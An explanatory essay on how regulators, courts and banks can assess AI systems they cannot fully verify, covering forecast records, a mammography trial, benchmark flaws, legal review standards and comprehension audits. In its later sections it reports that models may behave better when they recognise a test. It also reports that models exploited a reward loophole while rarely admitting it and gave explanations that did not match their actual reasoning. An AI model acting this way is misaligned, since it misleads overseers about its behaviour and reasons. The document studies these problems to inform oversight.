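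Average track error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next, which matters to people deciding whether to evacuate. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted track kept shifting between forecasts. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The Hurricane Center accepts slightly larger errors for steadier forecasts, and scores consistency separately. Its forecasters still choose and blend the models.

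### Breast screening in Sweden

A system's past record may look too good if the system happened to get easy cases. A randomised trial avoids this by letting chance decide which cases the system handles. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software sorted the mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

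The trial counted both the cancers that screening found and "interval cancers", which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Radiologists may have overlooked an interval cancer, or it may have grown later. Counting these cancers helps the researchers learn about errors that nobody noticed at the time. The table shows the results for the 105,915 women in the analysis, with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

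| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, and reduced the radiologists' workload. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the result is compatible with a rate from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and narrowly succeeded.

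The rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, and that about 82 interval cancers followed in the AI group and 93 in the other. AI therefore helped find nearly 80 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Since chance should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, many of the extra ones would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead doctors to treat tumours that would never have done harm, but the detection rate counts them as successes in either case.

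A health authority can use these results without understanding how the software reads an image. But the trial tested radiologists working with the software, so it is not evidence that the software could replace them.

### Outcomes that are rare, late or never seen

Hurricane forecasting and breast screening both provide many cases, and the outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion of the AI's work. A storm's path can be observed, and a biopsy can confirm a tumour. Feedback also arrives while it is still useful, within five days for a hurricane forecast and about two years for a mammogram. Many regulatory decisions have none of these advantages.

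Serious accidents at well-run plants are too rare to be a useful measure of how good a system's reviews are. Suppose the system behind the illustrative review has already reviewed 30 other chemical plants, and each has since run for five years without a major accident, for a total of 150 plant-years. Even if careless reviews had raised each plant's risk from one accident in 10,000 years to one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no accident in that time would be about 86 per cent.

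A drug's rare harms may appear only after it goes on sale. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has about a 74 per cent chance of including no cases. Once a million people have taken it, the drug will have harmed about 100 of them. Even then, doctors may not connect those cases with the drug, because some patients would have had liver failure anyway.

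Policy analysis often has no observable outcome to check it against. Suppose an AI system predicts that a new tax will reduce employment by 20,000. After the government introduces the tax, employment falls by 50,000 during a recession. Nobody can observe what employment would have been without the tax, so economists have to estimate it, using the kind of analysis that the government was trying to check.

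Regulators also see the results of only some of their decisions. A plant they refuse to license never runs, so they never find out whether the refusal was a mistake. A system that recommends too many refusals could therefore have a spotless record. The Swedish researchers avoided a similar problem by following the women screening had cleared as well as those it had called back.

Staff can still score smaller predictions. The illustrative review might predict how much a pipe wall will thin in a year, or how many times an alarm will sound. If 20 reviews each contain 30 such predictions, inspectors can score all 600 within a year or two. A poor score would be a good reason to distrust the reviews, but a good score is weaker evidence for trusting them, because a system may predict wear accurately and still overlook a shared power supply.

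### The rule of three

A system with no recorded failures may still have a fairly high failure rate. If staff have seen n independent cases without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies to a spot-check that finds no errors. The 150 plant-years without an accident are consistent with a rate of up to one accident per plant every 50 years, which no regulator would accept.

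The table shows how many cases a regulator would need before it could claim a given level of reliability with 95 per cent confidence. A single failure raises the number by more than half.

| Claim about the failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Time needed at 100 cases a year, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 20 | 60 | 95 | 7 months |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 3 years |
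| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 30 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 300 years |

As with a spot-check, staff need more cases if they overlook some failures. The cases must also be independent, which 100 reviews of nearly identical plants are not, because one misunderstanding could affect them all.

Staff can judge a system from fewer cases if they measure the size of each error instead of waiting for failures. A hurricane forecast that misses by 40 miles instead of 50 is useful evidence, although neither miss is an outright failure. A regulator could similarly record the difference between each predicted pressure and the measured one. Staff would learn something from every measurement, but even if the errors usually stayed below 2 per cent, they still wouldn't know how often the system makes a very large mistake.

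### Tests on cases with known answers

When outcomes come too late, a regulator can test the system on old files that its own experts settled, or on new cases that outside specialists work out in full. The regulator should keep these cases secret and decide in advance how it will use the system, including which outputs staff will check. If staff adjust the arrangement until it passes, they need a fresh set of cases to find out whether it works.

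Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied this procedure to AI agents that audit patients' medical records. For each agent, they chose the rule that sent the fewest cases to a human while meeting a target for accuracy, then froze the rule and tested it on new cases. They compared 16 systems on 750 cases. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5 per cent, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no difference between them. But to reach 76 per cent accuracy overall, people had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's mistakes were easier to identify in advance.

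For a regulator short of staff, this difference may matter more than the accuracy rate. If a system's stated confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, staff can focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong. However, 76 per cent is far below what a safety licence requires, and the method assumes that future cases will resemble those in the test.

### How known-answer tests wear out

A test of this kind needs people who can produce the right answers, and they become harder to find as systems improve. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers in April and May 2026. In the first round, ten models tried each question once and left 41 unsolved. By the end of September, after further attempts and with newer models, only one remained unsolved. The mathematicians concluded that writing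 exercises based on published research "has reached its limits" as a test of the best models.

A regulator can use questions that every good model answers correctly, because it wants to know whether a system is reliable, not how it ranks against others. But it also needs correct answers to grade against. An agency that has lost its last metallurgist can reuse the answers in the metallurgist's old files, but cannot work out new cases itself. Real outcomes help here, because an agency can compare a hurricane forecast with the storm's actual path even if none of its staff could have predicted it.

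Old files are less useful as tests if the system was trained on them. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which may include safety reviews that a regulator has put on its website. A system could then repeat the published conclusion without being able to reach it on its own. Unpublished files are safer, provided staff have not entered them into an AI tool whose supplier may keep them for training.

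Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tried to avoid this problem by collecting 50 theoretical physics problems with unpublished answers. Many contributors took a calculation from a recent paper and changed some of its parameters, so that the old answer no longer applied. A regulator that still has the software behind an old analysis could do the same, for example by changing the vessel's size and rerunning the calculation. Still, the team could not rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems. The models did almost as well without web access, which suggests they had memorised much of the relevant literature.

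The best system, GPT-6 Astra, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3. A world expert would typically need up to a day to solve one. At first the team thought Astra had got several more wrong, but the experts who had written those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be correct.

Such errors are common in other tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent mistakes by AI models on six physics tests:

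- In 194 cases, the question or the official answer was at fault. One question did not specify which of two conventions to use, and the energy it asked for differed by a factor of four between them.
- In 95 cases, the model's answer was right but the grading was wrong. One grading program gave no marks for the tension in a rope because the model had written the same formula in a different form.
- Only 19 were real mistakes by the model.

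For four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by one model had received no credit. This finds correct answers that were marked wrong, but misses wrong answers that were marked right. If the system and the expert who wrote the answer share a misconception, the system's answer is marked right and nobody has a reason to check it. A regulator should therefore recheck some of the system's answers that match the expert's.

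Errors in the official answers also limit what a test can show. If 3 of 300 answers are wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail 1 per cent of the time. Staff could not use that test to establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, however many times they ran it. Old mistakes may also persist for years. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that developers of new AI tests copy answers from older ones, errors included. Land used the pattern of results from 114 models to pick out suspicious answers, and 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious were wrong. Staff could use a similar method to choose which old files to send to a specialist.

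### When a record does not carry over

A good record applies only to the kind of work that produced it. In the 2025 hurricane season, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks better than the centre's conventional model. But it had essentially no skill at predicting how strong the storms would be, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Its accurate tracks therefore gave an emergency manager no good reason to trust its wind speeds.

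The Hurricane Center could see this because it scores tracks and strength separately. A regulator could likewise keep separate records for pressure calculations, wear estimates and judgements about common causes. It should also compare each new case with those in the record. If the system has reviewed 200 ammonia plants and the next application is for a hydrogen plant, the earlier reviews are some evidence that it can read drawings and find test reports, but little evidence that it understands how hydrogen weakens steel. Dividing the record leaves fewer cases in each part, so by the rule of three each part supports a weaker claim.

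The system may also change after its results are recorded. Meszaros reports that developers update AI weather models every few months or even weeks, compared with once a year at best for traditional ones. DeepMind's paper on its cyclone model covers the version that ran during the 2025 season, but the company put a later one into operation that October. According to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, the Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. Its main result came out more than three years after the last woman joined, so a hospital that buys the software now may get a different version. The FDA's assistant Elsa reached version 4.0 within a year of its launch.

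Suppliers do not always announce updates to their systems. A regulator could require its supplier to give notice of every update and to keep the old version running until staff have repeated their tests. The regulator need not discard the system's whole record after each update, since a small update to a reliable system usually leaves it reliable. But 3,000 successful cases with the old version do not establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for the new one.

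Language models may also behave differently when somebody is testing them. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside researchers found that leading models can often tell a test from real use, and that some behave better when they recognise a test. Much of this evidence concerns safety tests, where a model might avoid deception because it appears to be under observation. It is less clear how much the effect matters for routine technical work. A regulator still has reason to be cautious, because an old file with a tidy question and a single right answer may look like a test to the model.

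Staff can make tests harder to recognise by sending old cases through the same channel as real applications, with the same forms and untidy attachments. Scoring real outputs against later outcomes is better, because the record then comes from the system's actual work. Where outcomes take too long to appear, staff can spot-check current outputs and compare the results with the test. If the system gets 2 of 100 test cases wrong but 12 of 100 real ones, the regulator should stop relying on the test score until staff know why the results differ.

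## Judging the method and the reasons instead of the result

A regulator who has too few past results to judge a system can still examine how the system reached its conclusion. Courts have long done this with human experts. A judge who could not design a clinical trial can ask what evidence an expert used, which alternatives the expert considered and how the evidence leads to the conclusion.

### Hard look review

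Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US federal courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. When reviewing a pollution limit, for example, judges read the agency's evidence and reasons in the record and check whether the reasoning is coherent, without deciding whether the agency chose the best limit.

The Supreme Court gave this test its modern form in 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. A decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by a difference of expert opinion. The agency had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers were mostly choosing belts that drivers could easily detach. All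 nine justices found this reasoning inadequate because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. They could spot the omission without engineering expertise because the rule itself listed airbags as an option.

Lawyers call this "hard look" review, and judges have disagreed about how closely they can examine technical evidence. In a 1976 case about lead in petrol, Judge David Bazelon argued that judges without scientific training could not reliably review scientific evidence and should instead make sure that agencies exposed their reasoning to criticism. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether a decision was rational. Two years later the Supreme Court largely ruled out Bazelon's approach by barring courts from imposing procedures that the law did not require. Leventhal's approach survived, but the Court made a large exception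 to it in another 1983 case, when it upheld an assumption by the NRC that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, which weakens this kind of review on the subjects outsiders would find most difficult.

A regulator could apply the *State Farm* questions to the illustrative safety review. Its staff may notice that the review leaves out flooding, or that it describes a valve as reliable when the test records show two failures. But a wrong conclusion with a tidy explanation would pass. An agency that loses in court can often make the same decision again with better reasons, and an AI system can produce better-sounding reasons in minutes. For a human agency, writing an explanation is a safeguard because officials may discover while writing it that their case is weak. A regulator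 can't assume the same happens when an AI system writes one.

### Caputo's account of procedural review

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) traces this style of review to 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways. He argues that governments need experts to manage complicated technology, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Courts responded by requiring records, reasons and disclosure, which generalists can inspect without repeating the agency's work. Over time, these requirements increasingly replaced judgement of the substance. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted as much when he said "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" during deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case about emissions.

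The requirements also accumulated. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency lowered its annual limit for fine particles in the air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The change took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. The law requires a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but the agency's was 200 pages long, and few members of the public will read that much to find out why the limit changed. Caputo calls such delay and defensive paperwork a "scrutability tax". This example doesn't show how much of the delay came from procedure, because people also disagreed about the science and the cost.

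In Caputo's view, the Supreme Court has recently tried to make government easier to follow by moving power from expert agencies to judges, Congress and the president, at the price of making it less capable. Caputo would keep the experts and change what courts examine when an agency uses AI:

- *A dossier for each system.* The agency would record the system's purpose, test results, monitoring and versions, and add this to the evidence that a court can read.
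- *A trigger for important updates.* If a new version in effect changes the rule that the agency is applying, the agency would have to go through a new public process.
- *Deference to audit.* Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI tools against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of because of its general expertise.

The dossier and the trigger would help courts keep track of updates to systems such as the FDA's Elsa. Deferring to audits would save work because one audit can cover thousands of decisions. But the court would still have to judge whether the audit was any good, and an audit of average performance is weak evidence about one unusual plant.

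Caputo also expects AI to help judges examine large records and find the assumptions on which a decision depends. A judge can easily check an assumption that comes with a page number, but would have to read the record to discover one that the AI had missed. Caputo thinks a return to real review of substance is possible but more speculative, and that it depends on advances in scalable oversight and in methods for inspecting how models work.

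### Expert witnesses and Rule 702

Judges also have to decide which experts a jury may hear. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a qualified expert must show that it is more likely than not that

1. the expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge who decides the facts,
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods, and
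4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested a method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether there are standards for using it, and whether specialists generally accept it. A judge can look up most of the answers without being able to use the method. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that the rule on expert testimony neither required nor authorised judges to become amateur scientists.

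The Court said in *Daubert* that judges should examine the method and not the conclusion, but four years later it accepted that the two are hard to separate. In the later case, an electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs, and some of the electrician's experts relied on studies of infant mice injected with huge doses. Although animal studies are a respectable method, the Court allowed the trial judge to exclude the opinions because the studies differed too much from the electrician's case. A regulator may find the same fault in an AI-written review that applies a standard method to data from the wrong kind of plant.

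A judge can admit an expert's testimony without deciding that the expert is right. The other side can then challenge the testimony with its own expert, and the jury may reject it. When a regulator approves a plant, there is usually no such second stage, so the regulator needs a stricter test than "more likely than not reliable".

### The stalled proposal for Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover a party who offers AI output without an expert. For example, a police employee might run a facial recognition program and report a match without knowing how the program works. In 2025, a federal advisory committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such evidence.

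The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline, as Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, records. Only three gave unqualified support, 27 supported the rule with changes and 27 opposed it. The critics did not agree with each other:

- The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules already cover complex computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).
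- The Justice Department argued that the problem had yet to appear in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, answered that defenders were already seeing such evidence.
- Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) predicted that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, replied that courts can already admit AI evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.
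- Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. Taken literally, it might cover an email.

Roth's reply seems right about the current gap, but a formal route could still make parties more willing to use it. The committee tries to prevent this in its revised draft, which covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

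On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to discuss the revised draft with technical experts and lawyers in the autumn instead of sending it out for comment. That put the rule more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

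### What a judge could examine in a general-purpose model

The committee's draft note lists what a judge would usually consider under Rule 707. These questions suit a single-purpose program better than a general-purpose model, as the table shows.

| What the judge would consider | Facial recognition program | General-purpose model that wrote a safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the training data suits the case | An expert can compare the faces in the data with the people in the case | The training text is vast and often secret, and little of it may concern similar plants |
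| Whether tests resemble the case | Testers can use thousands of pairs of photographs with known answers | Few tests cover whole safety reviews, and results depend on the instructions and documents |
| Whether others can reproduce the output | The same version normally gives the same photographs the same score | The conclusion may vary between runs, and the supplier may withdraw the version |
| Whether independent evaluators have access | Evaluators can test the program on its one task | Evaluators may have tested other tasks |
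| Whether the other side knows how and why it works | An expert can describe how the program compares faces | The model can offer an explanation, which may not describe how it reached the answer |

A judge can learn more from the particular run than from the model in general. The party offering the review could disclose the model's version, its instructions, the documents it received, its searches and any earlier drafts. An opponent could then rerun the model several times with the documents in a different order. If the plant passes in 12 runs and fails in 8, the judge can see that the model's conclusion is fragile without understanding how the model works.

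According to the draft note, when nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown its method to be reliable. But the party could overcome this by having an expert explain the training and show, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low. This exception may matter more than the rule for a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person chose individually. Reviewing the method then mostly means reviewing past results, and can rule out rare failures no better than those results can.

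The committee also worried that nobody can cross-examine an AI system. People can question a language model about its conclusion, but its answers are new output and may not describe what happened during the original run. A model could defend a conclusion very well but have reached it in a different way from the one it describes.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise US banks, issued guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Its central principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed.

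Challengers need incentives to find faults, the competence to understand the model, and enough influence to make others act on their objections. They lack the incentives if their bonuses depend on launching the model. A regulator reviewing the illustrative plant has the influence, because it can refuse the licence, and its staff gain nothing by approving a bad review. But they lack part of the competence, and more independence or authority will not give it to them.

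Under the 2011 guidance, validators examine whether a model's design and assumptions make sense for its purpose, monitor how it performs in use, and compare its predictions with outcomes. If a supplier keeps a model's workings secret, the bank has to rely more on outcomes and on how the output responds to different inputs. The bank must also plan for the supplier withdrawing the model. A public body that rents an AI system is in much the same position.

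Supervisors revised the guidance in 2026 and left generative and agentic AI out of its scope because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that even the most mature discipline for managing model risk therefore excludes them. Banks still have to control the risks of such systems, and can ask who has the incentives, competence and influence to challenge them. But they lack guidance on judging whether a general-purpose model's design suits a particular task. A validator can examine why a credit model gives income a certain weight, but a language model has no comparable list of weights for the factors in a loan decision.

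### When stated reasons are not the real ones

All these procedures rely partly on explanations. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's smaller models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum and another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the columns and carrying the one, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

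Researchers describe an explanation as faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. Another Anthropic team measured this in 2025 by giving two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. When this happened, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The team also trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the loophole almost every time, but on most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

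Later that year, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that when a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, its written reasoning nearly always revealed it. A model can be swayed by a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a long calculation to complete it. This suggests that written reasoning is a better guide to complicated steps than to simple biases. These models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

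Simple biases may be more worrying for a regulator. If the applicant's instructions mention that the plant's owner expects approval by Friday, the system could lean towards approval but justify it only with valve tests and pressure calculations. Staff can test for this by removing the sentence and rerunning the review several times. They can also remove or change a fact that the system gives as a reason. If the system judges the plant safe because a relief valve passed its test, and still judges it safe when the file shows that the valve failed, the test result probably was not decisive. The system might have had another sufficient reason, but it should then be able to name one that staff can check.

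### Reasons as arguments

An explanation can misdescribe how a system reached its answer and still prove the answer correct, because a conclusion that follows from true premises is true. Carrying the one shows that 36 + 59 = 95, even if the model added the numbers another way. Likewise, Anthropic's researchers could check the attack on the cipher AES without knowing how Mythos found it.

In the illustrative review, staff can treat a calculation or a citation in this way, but judgements that weigh evidence are harder. Suppose the system has 30 inspection reports, 20 reassuring and 10 worrying. If it reaches a conclusion first and then selects support for it, it can cite eight reassuring reports accurately and leave out the rest. Every reason it gives would be true, but the reasons would not justify the conclusion. Staff can limit this danger by requiring the system to account for all 30 reports.

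Faithfulness also matters when a regulator wants to rely on the same system again. If the system did not reach its conclusion about one plant through the argument it gave, the quality of that argument does not show that the system will reason well about the next plant. The law also sometimes requires a public body to give its true reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the US census because the official reason, enforcing voting rights, appeared to be contrived. The Court required a genuine explanation but did not rule out ever asking the question. An agency that copies an AI system's reasons into its decision may be unable to say whether those reasons are its own.

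### Comprehension audits

Another approach is to test the people responsible for AI-made work instead of the system. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits at AI laboratories in which these staff must explain the work without AI help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues worry that staff will approve work they no longer understand. They cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs, without being significantly faster on average.

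Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains a model. They would study its code, results and history before telling the team, then call a meeting too soon for staff to learn the subject first. The meeting might last 90 minutes and would resemble a doctoral oral examination. Staff could use AI to find and display documents, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They would have to disclose anything they had learned only after approving the work.

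No single person would need to know everything, but for every important aspect at least one person would have to answer adequately. The required depth varies:

| Level | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process and decisions behind it |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | How the AI model works internally and the root causes of its behaviour, which few people in the industry can explain |

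A team could pass, pass on condition that it fills a minor gap by a deadline, or fail. A single critical gap would mean failure. The laboratory would then have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work, including for internal use, until auditors confirmed that staff understood the work. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its authority to release systems and have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would face no discipline, because people who feared for their jobs would have a reason to bluff. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the pause would continue during the appeal. If an expert left, colleagues extending that person's work on an important system would have about two months to learn it.

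The proposal relies on sampling. If 25 per cent of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would find at least one failure 99 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent would fail, 17 audits would find none about 42 per cent of the time, and auditors would need 90 for a 99 per cent chance of finding one. Auditors would therefore also pick work that showed signs of hasty review. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published rules for advanced AI that make continued development depend on evidence that staff understand it.

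### Audits at a regulator

A regulator could ask the applicant's engineers to explain the 400-claim review they submitted, and an outside auditor could ask the regulator's own reviewers to explain why they accepted it. Questioning the engineers is probably more useful, because they know the plant and chose to submit the review. If none of them can explain why two failures are unlikely to happen together, the regulator has a good reason to send the review back.

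Both versions need a competent examiner. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors with the qualifications of subject experts, which the regulator's staff lack. The regulator might hire a specialist for a day instead of employing one all year. The specialist could spend that day on five decisive claims without repeating the analysis.

The consequences of failing the audit would also have to change. A laboratory delays its own release when its staff fail, but if a regulator's reviewer fails, the applicant has to wait even though the review may be correct. The regulator should therefore assign another reviewer or pay for outside help, and refuse the licence only if the evidence is inadequate. Where the law sets a deadline for decisions, the regulator would have to hold the audit early.

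Standards for the audit would be difficult to set. Nobody at the regulator could have written the review unaided, so everyone would fail an audit that required deep understanding of every claim. An audit could reasonably require reviewers to know which claims are decisive, what each depends on, who checked it and how. A reviewer who relied on a specialist for the reactor chemistry should be able to explain what the specialist did and did not examine.

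### Whether understanding is enough to find errors

A reviewer can fully understand an argument and still accept a false premise. For example, a reviewer might explain, without notes, why the pressure in a sealed vessel cannot exceed about 9 bar if nothing heats the gas above 600 °C, and earn full marks in an audit. But if a fire in the next building could heat the gas to 1,000 °C, the pressure could reach about 13 bar, above the vessel's limit of 12, and the vessel could burst.

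Understanding helps because it shows the reviewer which premise to check. Someone who knows why the 600 °C matters, and not just the final figure, will ask where it came from. Understanding helps less if the reviewer learned the subject from the review itself, because they may have learned its mistakes too. Si and colleagues found that AI explanations led fact-checkers to accept convincing errors.

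People can also find errors, or rule them out, without this kind of understanding. Using Freivalds' check, someone who has no idea what the matrices describe can detect a wrong matrix product. Mathematicians certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, although nobody could explain it from beginning to end. That proof would have failed a comprehension audit, so a regulator that accepted only what its staff understood would sometimes reject correct work despite excellent evidence for it.

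Besides asking reviewers to explain the argument, an auditor could therefore ask which facts would reverse the conclusion if they were false. The auditor could also ask which of those facts somebody checked against a source other than the review, such as a test record, a measurement or a separate calculation. A reviewer who answers that the conclusion depends on the 600 °C figure, and that nobody checked it this way, has understood the review well and found the next thing to check.
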